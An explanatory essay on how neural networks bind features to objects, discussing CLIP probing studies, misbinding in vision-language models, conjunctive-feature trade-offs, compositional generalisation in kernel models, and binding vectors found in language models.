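CLIP, an OpenAI model that many vision-language models use as their vision encoder, has a simpler design. One encoder turns an image into a single vector, another does the same for a caption, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how well they match. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, gave CLIP an image and two captions, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". CLIP chose the right caption with an accuracy of 0.56 on computer-generated scenes of simple solids, and 0.51 and 0.50 on two sets of animal images, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

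Other researchers had already concluded from results like these that CLIP represents a scene as a "bag of words", an unordered collection of concepts. But the test compares an image vector with a text vector, so it can't show whether either one lacks information about which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues examined each kind of vector separately. For each type of object, they trained a linear probe to read the object's colour from the vector for the whole scene, such as the colour of the cube in a scene with a cube and a sphere. The test scenes contained pairings of colour and object that were absent from the training data. Across the three sets of images, the probes were right 95 to 99 per cent of the time for images and at least 99 per cent of the time for captions.

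Koishigarina and colleagues compare these figures with random guessing among four or eight attributes, which would be right 25 or 12 per cent of the time. This baseline is too low, because a probe can be right half of the time using only a bag of words that contains two colours. They also made a more informative comparison, with new encoders trained to recognise which attributes were present but not to associate them with objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for captions. A text encoder can therefore retain much of the pairing even when its training doesn't reward it, which makes CLIP's high score for captions less remarkable. For images, the gap between 66 and 96 per cent is much stronger evidence that CLIP represents the pairing.

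If both vectors contain the pairing, why can't CLIP match them? Write the image vector as m + tu and the caption vector as m + t′w. Here m contains everything the two scenes have in common, and u and w are directions of length 1, at right angles to m, that carry the pairing. The numbers t and t′ are 1 for "orange square and blue triangle" and −1 for the swapped version. The inner product of the two vectors is

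m · m + t t′ (u · w).

A probe can read t from the image and t′ from the caption without error. But if u and w are at right angles, the last term is zero, and the correct caption gets the same score as the incorrect one. If u and w pointed in the same direction, the correct caption would score 2 more than the incorrect one.

CLIP is close to the right-angle case. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights of the image probes with those of the caption probes and found cosine similarities of only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 on the three sets. They then trained a single matrix to transform the caption vectors, using swapped captions as wrong answers and leaving both CLIP encoders unchanged. The similarities rose to 0.75, 0.78 and 0.65, and accuracy on new scenes to 0.95, 0.97 and 0.94.

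This result implies that most of the error comes from how images and text are matched. If the image encoder had lost the pairing of features with objects, both scenes would produce the same vector. Any method of scoring captions would then choose the same caption for both scenes and be right for only one, an accuracy of 0.5. The same argument applies if both captions produced the same vector. Transforming the caption vectors can't restore missing information, so an accuracy of 0.95 is possible only if both encoders preserve the pairing.

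Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training never required it to line up the two directions. During training, CLIP has to pick the right caption for an image from a batch of captions that mostly describe other things. A caption with the same words in a different arrangement rarely appears among them, so recognising the words is enough. The matrix also helped with real photographs, raising accuracy from 0.62 to 0.74 on a test with captions in which two parts had been swapped, but it made CLIP slightly worse at classifying images of single objects.

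In crowded scenes, the image vector does lose information. As the number of objects increased, the probes for captions stayed above 80 per cent accuracy, but those for images fell from about 90 per cent with two objects to about 60 per cent. Linear classifiers did better on the narrower question of whether there was a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. They were right more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 35 objects, while matching the images to captions did no better than chance.

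Neurons shared between features in CLIP's vision encoder might contribute to the loss. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* found single neurons there that respond to several features, including one that is active for both circles and squares. Features that shared more of these neurons tended to have image vectors that were closer together and easier to mistake for one another, though the paper describes the correlation as weak. It also measured error by how often an image's vector lay closest to the average for the wrong feature, which captures confusion between features rather than an exchange of features between objects.

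### Several cars in one photograph

Most of these experiments used artificial scenes, but for *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 524 natural images, each with three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars, cups or people. They asked seven vision-language models 9,580 questions, such as what colour the leftmost car was or where the red car was. They counted an answer as "misbinding" if it was wrong for the object in question but right for another object in the same group.

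Misbinding occurred in 5.8 per cent of all answers from Gemini-3.5-Flash and 9.3 per cent of those from Qwen3-VL-Plus, the two commercial models. For the five models with published weights, the rate ranged from 13.7 to 34 per cent. In six of the seven models, these errors were more common than answers that fitted none of the objects. So binding errors also occur with ordinary photographs and in stronger models, though less often.

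About 81 per cent of the misbindings involved an object next to the right one, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. But many errors would involve neighbours by chance. In a group of n objects in a row, a randomly chosen wrong object is next to the right one with an average probability of 2/n, and 391 of the 529 groups had only three objects. If each object in the collection were equally likely to be the right answer, about 60 per cent of random exchanges would involve neighbours. The observed share is about 20 percentage points higher.

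Some of the errors may not be binding errors. A model that miscounts when looking for the third car from the left will pick the car beside it and may then report that car's colour correctly. It found the wrong object, and this kind of mistake would usually lead to a neighbouring one.

Cropping the image around the right object had mixed effects. It reduced misbinding on the questions concerned from 34 to 15 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, the model with the highest error rate, and from 22 to 11 per cent for MiniCPM-V. The two commercial models did slightly worse with cropped images. Cropping removes the other objects, but the researchers also had to change the question, because "third from the left" makes no sense in an image of one car. The improvement could therefore come from removing the other objects or from the model no longer having to find the right car.

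### Does sharing features cause the interference?

Both people and networks make these errors, and one theory is that the errors share a cause. In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue that the features that help a system generalise also limit how many things it can process at once, which they call the "curse of generalization". The title refers to the psychologist George Miller, who noticed in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory and show similar limits in quite different tasks. He suspected that the similarity was a coincidence.

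In one memory test, people see several coloured squares and, after a pause, say whether the square at one position has changed colour. Performance drops sharply beyond four or five squares. A system that represents colour and position separately can handle new combinations with few features, but it must keep track of which colour goes with which position. Two blue squares also share a feature, so their representations overlap. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) uses nearly the same case, a blue object at the upper left and another at the lower right, to explain why working memory holds so little.

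Frankland and colleagues describe another source of confusion. Similar feature values often have similar representations. This lets a system apply what it has learnt about red things to orange things, but also makes it easier to mistake a red square for an orange one.

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) formalised this part of the theory as a theorem in *Bound by semanticity*. They consider two tasks in which a system sees two items and a probe. In the similarity task, which measures generalisation, the system has to say which item is closer to the probe. In the identification task, which measures how well the system keeps items apart, the probe is identical to one of the items and the system has to say which. In both tasks, the system chooses an item with a probability proportional to its perceived similarity to the probe.

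In the simplest version, the system perceives two things as similar (1) if they are within a certain distance of each other, and as completely different (0) otherwise. Let b be the fraction of all possible items that lie within this distance of a given item, and assume that it is the same everywhere. In the identification task, the wrong item falls within range of the probe with probability b. The system then has to guess between the two, and otherwise it is right. The probability of a correct answer is

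p_I = (1 − b) + b/2 = 1 − b/2.

In the similarity task, exactly one of the two items is within range with probability 2b(1 − b), and it must be the closer one. If both or neither are within range, the system guesses. This gives

p_S = 2b(1 − b) + ½[1 − 2b(1 − b)] = ½ + b − b².

As b grows from 0 to ½, the similarity task gets easier and identification gets harder. Beyond ½, performance on both declines because both items are too often within range. With n items in view, the probability of correct identification is [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ]/(nb), which is close to 1/(nb) for large n. The table lists values from these formulas.

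| b | Similarity, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Identification, 4 items | Identification, 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

When b has the best value for judging similarity, a system correctly identifies an item from a set of two 75% of the time, but an item from a set of eight only 25% of the time. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that this is why networks that generalise well have trouble with many objects.

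The trade-off depends on the assumption that the system cannot compare things that are far apart. If perceived similarity instead fell exponentially with distance and the system could detect even the faintest similarity, a steep enough decline would make it nearly perfect at both tasks. The size of the trade-off also depends on the shape of the decline. For items on a circle whose similarity falls linearly to zero, b = 0.5 gives 0.80 for the similarity task and 0.85 for identification, compared with 0.75 for both in the simplest version.

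To test whether training produces such a limit, Nurisso and colleagues used the kind of small network that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition, with 50 items and ten dimensions. Training it to reconstruct its input improved identification but not similarity judgements. Training it to judge similarity between points on a circle improved both until the network reached the predicted boundary, after which identification kept improving while similarity judgements got worse. Training itself produced a limit on distance, because the network gave distant points negative inner products, which its final ReLU turned into zeros.

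They also trained a larger image classifier on photographs of birds. The more the training rewarded it for judging which species were close relatives, the worse it became at identifying species. This is more direct evidence for a trade-off than the correlations in the search task, because the researchers changed the reward themselves. In their tests of existing models, three language models became unreliable at judging which of two people was born closer to a given year when that year was far from both birth dates. Two vision-language models had similar difficulty judging which of four shapes was closest to a distant cross. These results fit the assumption of limited range, but they can't show a trade-off because the tests did not measure identification.

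Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem assumes non-compositional representations, in which each item is one point in a space and errors occur when two points are too close together. The theorem therefore applies to mistaking a red square for an orange one. It doesn't cover swapping the colours of a red square and a blue circle, where every feature is easy to identify and only the pairing is uncertain.

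## More specific constituents and what they cost

Conjunctive features such as "red square" record which colour belongs to which shape. They also reduce false alarms when a concept has more than two properties. Suppose a detector has to find an object with four particular features in a scene with ten objects. Each object has any given feature with probability 0.05, independently of its other features and of the other objects.

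The simplest detector fires whenever all four features are present somewhere in the scene. Each feature appears in at least one of the ten objects with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 0.401, so all four appear with a probability of 0.401⁴, about 0.026. Some object has all four in only about 0.00006 of scenes, so nearly all of this detector's activations are spurious.

If the detector instead reads two conjunctive features, one for the first two properties and one for the other two, it fires less often. A given object has both properties of a pair with probability 0.05², or 0.0025. At least one of the ten objects has them with probability 1 − 0.9975¹⁰, or about 0.025, and both pairs occur among the ten objects with probability about 0.0006. The detector therefore fires about 42 times less often than before, but most of its activations are still spurious, because one object can have the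 first pair and another object the second.

The same calculation for other numbers of objects shows how much clutter matters.

| Objects in the scene | Detector with four separate features fires | Detector with two pair features fires |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.06% |
| 20 | 17% | 0.24% |
| 40 | 58% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 98% | 4.9% |

With 100 objects, the first detector fires for almost every scene and is useless, while the second still rules out 95 per cent of scenes. Clutter also affects trained models. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, could find a digit among other digits. It did worse as the number of digits grew, both when they all had the same colour and when only a combination of shape and colour identified the target, though the correlations were weak (−0.27 and −0.24).

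Even 0.0006 may be too high for a system that runs many detectors many times a second. *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* (2013) gives the example of spider detectors. If each had a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, a person would see 100 phantom spiders every second. The paper puts the acceptable rate at about one in 100 million, or one phantom spider about every 17 minutes. *GAVEL*, a system that monitors language models for misuse, uses rules that require several narrow activation detectors, and researchers have reported that these rules are more precise than one broad classifier.

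### Features that occur together

The calculation assumed that features are independent, but real features often aren't. Suppose the target is a toy duck on wheels, with a beak, feathers, wheels and an axle. Each feature still occurs on 5 per cent of objects, but half of the objects with a beak also have feathers and vice versa, and the same is true of wheels and axles. Whether an object has a beak or feathers is independent of whether it has wheels or an axle.

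In scenes with ten objects, a detector that reads the four features separately now gives a false alarm 6.2 per cent of the time. One that reads the pairs "beak and feathers" and "wheels and axle" gives one 4.4 per cent of the time. Using pairs makes false alarms only 1.4 times rarer, compared with more than 40 times when the features were independent. Many birds activate the first pair and many carts activate the second, so a bird next to a cart is often enough to cause a false alarm.

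Pairing the features differently restores the gain. A detector that uses "beak and wheels" and "feathers and axle" gives a false alarm in only 0.03 per cent of scenes, because few objects other than toy ducks have either combination. It still uses two pair features, so the improvement comes entirely from choosing better pairs.

Conjunctive features can also be correlated with each other, and then multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong rate for the combination. Suppose the properties are independent again, and a detector requires three overlapping pairs: the first property with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth. Multiplying the pairs' probabilities gives 0.025³, or about 0.000015. But the target is present in 0.00006 of scenes and always activates all three pairs, so the detector must fire at least four times as often as that.

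### Choosing features to recognise words

Mel and Fiser (2000), in *Minimizing Binding Errors Using Learned Conjunctive Features*, studied these trade-offs for conjunctive features that respond to a combination wherever it appears. Their system has to recognise objects in any pose, without first separating them from their surroundings. They derived formulas that predict its accuracy from the number of objects it must distinguish, the number of features it has, the complexity of each object, and the "clutter load", the amount of material in view at once.

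The earlier example shows why more complex objects can make false alarms either less or more likely. If the target has six features instead of four, all six must occur by chance to cause a false alarm, and the probability falls from 0.026 to 0.401⁶, about 0.004. But if the other objects also have 50% more features, each has any given feature with probability 0.075. The probability of a false alarm then rises back to 0.025, so the two effects almost cancel.

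Mel and Fiser tested their model on text, with words as the objects and other words as the clutter. A detector for "cat" that checks only for the letters c, a and t also fires for "act". One that checks for the adjacent pairs "ca" and "at" rejects "act", but still fires when "cab" appears next to "mat". Such false detections become more likely as more text comes into view.

Text has the same complication as the toy duck, because some letters are much more common than others and many occur together. A "q", for example, nearly always comes with a "u". After Mel and Fiser corrected the model for unequal probabilities and for dependence between features, it fitted the recognition rates in their simulations well across a wide range of clutter loads, word lengths and numbers of features. This is good evidence that the formulas capture the main causes of error in text. Photographs are harder, since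 their features are less clear-cut than printed letters and one object can hide another.

They then used the model to choose features with a greedy algorithm, which at each step adds the conjunctive feature most likely to distinguish the objects from the clutter around them. The resulting codes were compact, the chosen features were largely uncorrelated, and most of them combined only a few elements. A greedy algorithm can still miss the best set, because a feature that helps little on its own may be useful with another that hasn't been added yet.

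Most of the benefit comes from short combinations because a useful feature has to be rare in the clutter but should also occur in many of the words that the system has to recognise. Long combinations of letters are rare but help with only a few words, whereas short ones help with many and may already be rare enough. In English text, the letter "z" is rarer than the pair "in", so for recognising "zinc" the single letter excludes more clutter than the pair. The lack of correlation also makes sense, because adding "qu" to a code that already has a feature for "q" excludes hardly any more clutter.

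In *A Study Using n-gram Features for Text Categorization*, Fürnkranz (1998) found a similar pattern when a program learnt rules for sorting newsgroup posts and Reuters news articles by topic. After he removed very common words such as "the", sequences of two or three words were the most useful, and longer sequences made the program less accurate. The task is rather different, because the program classifies a whole document instead of finding an object in clutter. Long sequences may have done badly because they seldom occur in more than one document.

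### The number of combinations

A network that must detect any possible target has to cover every pair of features. A thousand features make 499,500 pairs, 166 million triples and 41 billion groups of four. The same neurons can help compute many conjunctions if few features are active at once, but more specific features also appear in fewer training examples. In the first example, each single feature was present on one object in 20 and each pair on one in 400, so a network has 20 times fewer examples from which to learn what a pair means. Similarly, when a larger sparse autoencoder splits a general latent into several narrower ones, there are fewer examples of each.

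Giving every complete object its own neuron would take many more. Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, consider objects with 32 properties, such as shape, size and colour, each with 16 possible values. That makes 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, different objects. Giving each pair of values its own neuron would take only about 127,000, because there are 496 ways to choose two properties and 256 combinations of values for each.

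Cer and O'Reilly argue that a network could manage with far fewer neurons if each one responded to several conjunctions. For N objects with D properties and F values each, the minimum number of on-off neurons is

N × D × log₂ F.

Four objects in their example would need 4 × 32 × 4 = 512. This includes only the patterns needed to distinguish the scenes. A code that reached the minimum would be like Thorpe's dense code, where a later neuron usually can't pick out a property with a weighted sum. Cer and O'Reilly acknowledge that real weights might not be able to produce such a code.

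O'Reilly and Busby (2001), in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, start with six neurons, for red, green, blue, square, circle and triangle. Two objects with different colours and different shapes produce nine possible patterns, each of which fits two scenes. They add one neuron that fires if there is a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. It fires for a red circle next to a green square, but not for a red square next to a green circle. This neuron distinguishes the two scenes in all nine cases, whereas using one neuron for each conjunction would have required adding nine.

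A later neuron can easily detect a red circle from this code, because one is present exactly when "red", "circle" and the extra neuron are all active. Detecting a red square takes another layer, because the weight from the extra neuron would have to be both negative and positive. It must be negative to tell a red square and a green circle from a red circle and a green square, but positive to tell a red square and a blue triangle from a red triangle and a blue square. The extra neuron also isn't enough for three objects, because an on-off neuron can divide the six possible pairings of colours and shapes into only two groups.

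### Networks that learn conjunctive features

O'Reilly and Busby also wanted to know whether a network would learn such features by itself. Their network was shown two objects on a 4 × 4 grid and had to report which object was at a given position or where a given object was. For other questions, it had to report whether the second object was to the left of, to the right of, above or below the first. Each object combined two of eight features, which makes 28 possible objects, and the researchers left two of them out of training.

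After training, many of the 200 neurons in the middle layer responded to small combinations of object features, positions and relations. Others were more general, responding to a position whatever the object, or to an object's features wherever it was. When O'Reilly and Busby trained the network on 16,000 of the 62,400 possible scenes, it was about 95 per cent correct on familiar objects in new positions. It was about 80 per cent correct when they used about 6,000 scenes. Its error rate on the two new objects never fell below about 15 per cent.

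The totals make these results look more impressive than they are. The larger training set covered a quarter of the scenes, but it included 400 of the 416 possible object-position pairs, so the test mostly required the network to recombine familiar pairs with other objects. O'Reilly and Busby also contrast their 200 neurons with the 62,400 scenes, but a code with one neuron for each familiar object in each position would need only 416, about twice as many as they used.

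Generalisation also depended on the learning method. O'Reilly and Busby used an algorithm called Leabra, in which neurons compete to be active and strengthen their connections with other neurons that are active at the same time. Leabra generalised about twice as well as a method that learnt only from errors.

Networks don't necessarily learn strong conjunctive features, even where these would prevent mistakes. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) measured how similar a vision-language model's representations of different objects were during a search task, and compared the results with two ideal patterns. In a compositional code, a green L is partly similar to a green T and to a red L, whereas in a fully conjunctive code it is no more similar to these than to a red T. The model's similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive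 one. The second correlation may be fairly high only because each object is most similar to itself in both patterns. The comparison doesn't rule out a weak conjunctive component, which would hardly change the similarities but could still record which colour belongs to which letter.

### Different wholes with the same parts

Features for pairs of properties don't remove every ambiguity. Suppose objects can be large or small, red or blue, and square or circular, and a network has a feature for every pair of properties, such as "large and red". One scene contains a large red square, a large blue circle, a small red circle and a small blue square. Another contains a small red square, a small blue circle, a large red circle and a large blue square. Each scene activates all twelve pair features, so only features for three properties, such as "large red square", can distinguish them.

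Sequences have a similar problem. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense. To record order, they described each word by its overlapping triples of sounds, an idea from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. With letters in place of sounds and # for the edge of a word, "cat" becomes #ca, cat and at#. These triples fit together in only one way, so they determine the word. With 35 different sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, so Rumelhart and McClelland used 460 coarser units, each responding to many triples with similar sounds.

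Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticised the model at length in 1988. One of their counterexamples came from Oykangand, an Australian language in which "algal" means straight and "algalgal" means ramrod-straight. The triples for "algal" are

#al, alg, lga, gal, al#.

"Algalgal" contains the same five triples, with the middle three occurring twice. Neither a code that records only which triples are present nor its coarser version can distinguish the two words.

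Longer combinations only shift the ambiguity to longer strings. With groups of four letters, "algalgal" contains "galg" and "algal" doesn't, so the code distinguishes them. But "algalgal" now has the same groups as "algalgalgal". Whatever the group length, a sufficiently repetitive word will have the same groups as another string. Counting how often each triple occurs would separate the two Oykangand words, but on-off units represent only whether a triple is present.

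Triples can also be too specific. "Slit" and "silt" sound alike and use the same letters, but they share no triples, so what a network learns about one doesn't carry over to the other. People cope much better with rearranged letters, and easily read "rghit" as "right" even though the two share no triples either. Agrawal et al. argue in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex* that a compositional code for letters can explain how people read jumbled words.

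A detector that only checks for certain parts also fires for anything that contains those parts and more. For example, a detector for the letters "cat" in a row fires for "catalogue". *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* describes a partial solution to this problem in VisNet, a model of the visual system. Its neurons compete to respond to combinations of features, and its first layer learns where the features are relative to each other before later layers learn to ignore an object's position. When researchers trained VisNet on every possible combination of the four sides of a square, it learnt a separate representation for each one, even though some of the shapes contained others.

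### Generalising from the combinations seen in training

Conjunctive features let a network memorise the right answer for each combination in its training data. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) worked out mathematically how kernel models respond to new combinations. Kernel models are simplified networks with a fixed representation of the input. Training changes only the weights they use to add up features into an answer.

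The theory applies to representations in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that the model's answer for an input from the training data, such as a red square, has the form

f(red, square) = f₁(red) + f₂(square) + f₁₂(red square).

The last term is specific to the conjunction and lets the model fit any training data, including arbitrary exceptions. For a combination that wasn't in the training data, the model has no such term and can only add f₁ and f₂. With three components, it can also add terms for any pairs that appeared in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this "conjunction-wise additivity".

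Some tasks are impossible under this restriction. Suppose A, B and C belong to one hidden group and D, E and F to another, and the model learns from examples whether two items match. If A matches B and B matches C, it should infer that A matches C. For new pairs, f₁(A) + f₂(C) and f₁(D) + f₂(F) must both be high, while f₁(A) + f₂(F) and f₁(D) + f₂(C) must both be low. This is impossible for the same reason that a single neuron can't detect only black circles and white triangles. The model can still rank items, because it can give each item a value and subtract one value from the other. It can therefore infer that A > C from A > B and B > C.

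### Memorization leak

Even when the model could get new combinations right, training may not find the right solution. Suppose the model must learn to add two numbers between −4 and 4, which it sees only as arbitrary symbols, and every training example contains a zero. It trains on examples such as 3 + 0 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4, and we then test it on 3 + 4.

The model could assign the value 3 to the symbol for 3, or it could assign it to the conjunction "3 with 0". Both fit the training data, but only the first helps with 3 + 4. Training by gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights overall, which splits the value between the two. If the representation gives each number a strength of 0.4 and their conjunction a strength of 0.2, the symbol gets 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of the value, and the conjunction gets the rest. For 3 + 4, the model then outputs 4.7 instead of 7, even though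 it fits the training data perfectly. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a "memorization leak".

More varied training reduces the leak. If each number appears with p different partners, all p examples increase the value of its symbol, but only one increases the value of each conjunction. With a strength of s for each number and c for the conjunction, the model gets this fraction of the right answer:

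m = ps / (ps + c).

The answer to 3 + 4 rises to 6.0 with three partners and to 6.4 with five. It reaches 7 only if c is zero, which means the representation has no conjunctive feature for the pair.

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on ordinary image networks, which also change their internal representations during training. The networks saw two pictures side by side, each from a category that stood for a number, and had to add the two numbers. As the theory predicts, their answers for new combinations were too close to zero by a roughly constant factor. This error shrank when the training data included more combinations. When the researchers moved two handwritten digits closer together, a convolutional network represented them more conjunctively and its answers to new combinations got worse. Its accuracy on new pictures of familiar combinations didn't change systematically,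 so the closer digits weren't simply harder to read. Distance had a much smaller effect on vision transformers.

### Shortcut bias

In another task, the context determines which of two features matters. In context 1, the model should answer "yes" if the first feature indicates yes, and in context 2, if the second does. The hardest version leaves one kind of combination out of training.

| First feature | Second feature | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | In training? |
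|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A model can ignore both features and always answer "yes" in context 1 and "no" in context 2. This shortcut is right for four of the six training cases, and the model can memorise the other two with conjunctions of all three components. The shortcut is always wrong on the combination left out of training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the tendency to learn it "shortcut bias". Each of their kernel models got either all of the new cases right or none of them. The image networks did worse than chance on the hardest version. They did better than chance when fewer combinations were left out, because the shortcut is then less accurate in training.

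In the hardest version, the kernel models succeeded only if their representations had strong features for pairs of components relative to those for single components. A pair feature helps with a new input only if that pair appeared in training. Pair features therefore help here, where training included every pairing of a context with a feature, but hurt in the addition task, where every pair of numbers in the test was new.

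This may also explain a successful experiment by Cer and O'Reilly. Their network was given three items in a row and an instruction to reorder them. After training on 432 examples, a third of all possible cases, it made two errors on 138 new ones. The correct output in each position depends only on the instruction and one of the input items. There were 108 possible pairs of an instruction and an item in a particular position, and each training example contained three of them, so each pair appeared about 12 times on average during training. The new cases required the network to combine familiar pairs in new ways, which the theory allows.

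Lippl and Stachenfeld proved their results only for models with fixed representations, and they note that other ways of learning might avoid these limits. They did not test the theory on large language models.

A system could also use general and specific features for different purposes. Cer and O'Reilly propose that the back of the brain's cortex slowly learns small, overlapping conjunctions, which let people apply what they know to new things. The hippocampus, a region important for memory, quickly stores large conjunctions that represent whole episodes. These conjunctions overlap very little, so a new memory hardly disturbs old ones, but what a person learns from one episode also doesn't carry over to others.

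## Binding general features in context

A network can keep its features general and record which of them go together in each new text or scene, instead of learning many conjunctive features. One method is to attach a temporary label, or index, to everything that belongs to the same object. A scene with ten objects needs ten indices, however many features the network has. An index works much like a role vector in a tensor product, except that its only meaning is something like "first object" or "second object". The other method is to process the objects one at a time, so that their features are less likely to get mixed up.

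### Binding vectors in language models

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found indices of this kind in language models. For example, they told LLaMA-30B, an early model from Meta, that Alice's home is the French capital and Bob's is the Thai one, and asked which city Bob lives in. The model can't have learnt this from its training data, so its activations must record that "Bob" goes with "Thailand". Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a binding vector to its representation of each name and each country:

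Alice: f(Alice) + e₁, France: f(France) + a₁

Bob: f(Bob) + e₂, Thailand: f(Thailand) + a₂

Here f(Alice) represents Alice, e₁ and a₁ mark the first pair, and e₂ and a₂ mark the second. To answer the question, the model selects the country whose binding vector is paired with Bob's. This works only because a transformer keeps separate activations for each word. Adding the four words' activations together would lose the pairing.

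To test the proposal, the researchers subtracted the activations for the first country from those for the second and averaged the result over 500 sampled texts. The countries varied between texts, so their effects averaged out and left the difference a₂ − a₁. Adding this difference to the activations for "France" and subtracting it from those for "Thailand" should make the model answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the names' binding vectors instead should have the same effect, and swapping those of both the countries and the names should restore the original answers. The table shows how often the model's answers matched the original text.

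| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' binding vectors | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' binding vectors | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Use random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

An accuracy near 0 means the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the swap had only destroyed the information about who lives where, the model would have guessed and been right half the time.

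Once the model has added the binding vectors, it matches names to countries using those vectors rather than the words' positions in the text. Transformers mark each word's position with a code. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the codes so that the two names appeared to have traded places, the answers hardly changed. The binding vectors themselves may still depend on which pair came first.

Binding vectors also carry over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, vectors from the same task gave 0.88. Vectors from a task about fruits gave 0.80, those from a task about coloured shapes 0.71, and those from short biographies only 0.47. The researchers found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of two families, and the swaps worked better in larger models. They also found that the model used a different mechanism for one question-answering task.

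An index can also be ambiguous. When the researchers moved two binding vectors close together, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent because the model could no longer distinguish the pairs. Each extra object needs an index far enough from the others, so indices do not remove interference completely.

### Longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt used two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 pairs in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model has to answer what Tim loves. The researchers also ran the model on a second text, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the activations at the last word of the second text into the run on the first.

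The new answer shows what the activations encoded. The model should answer "jam" if they encoded "the second pair", "ale" if they encoded "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if they pointed to the word "pie". All three answers occurred. With 20 groups, position in the list controlled the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers from Gemma 2 2B, the model examined most closely. Many other answers came from groups near the right one, as expected if neighbouring positions have similar indices.

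The models make up for imprecise position information by also using the words themselves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a formula that combines an imprecise position with the two other signals, and its predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to Gemma's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely. Position alone explains the models' behavior well for short lists but badly for long ones. When the researchers put 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler between the groups, position information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

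According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), other researchers have located the indices in a small subspace of the activations, where the indices encode the order of the items. Changing a name's activations within this subspace attaches the name to a different attribute. But *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) points out that most of this work concerns fixed facts, such as which box an apple is in. A model also has to update the pairing if someone moves the apple.

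### Locations as indices

Location is a natural index for objects in an image, because two objects rarely occupy the same place. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) tested whether Qwen2-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, uses location this way. The model was given an image of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, and had to describe the last one. At the final word of the caption, activations in layers 19 and 20 depended mainly on the undescribed object's location. Its colour and shape became prominent only in layers 23 to 27. The model therefore seems to work out the location first and then retrieve the features there.

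To test this, the researchers copied the outputs of individual attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that select and copy information) from one run to another. Suppose the first image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the second image has them swapped. In both runs, the caption has already mentioned the red square, so the model should describe the blue circle next. If a head's output represents "blue circle", copying it from the second run into the first should change nothing. If it represents "left", the model should describe the red square again. Copying the outputs of heads in layers 18 to 21 made the model more likely to describe the red square, so these heads carry the location. A similar test found heads that carry the object's features, mostly in layers 21 to 27.

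An attention head selects image regions by comparing a vector from the current word with a "key" from each region. Assouel and colleagues measured the average difference between the keys at two locations and used it to swap the locations' indices, much as Feng and Steinhardt had swapped binding vectors. When they asked for the colour of one of four shapes, the swap was 93 to 99 per cent effective at making the model give the colour of the object at the other location. It was much less effective in earlier layers.

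The model makes more binding errors when objects share colours and shapes, and the information about location is also weaker in such images. To test whether this weakness causes the errors, the researchers replaced the activations at the final word with an average from images where the objects had more distinct features and the missing object was in the same place.

| Objects in the image | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, location replaced |
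|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so poor information about location causes many of the errors. The remaining errors must have another cause, such as mistakes in reading the features at the correct location. Shared features aren't the only problem either, because the model made errors in a fifth of the images with 16 objects and distinct features. The replacement supplies the correct location to the model, so it can be used only when someone already knows that location.

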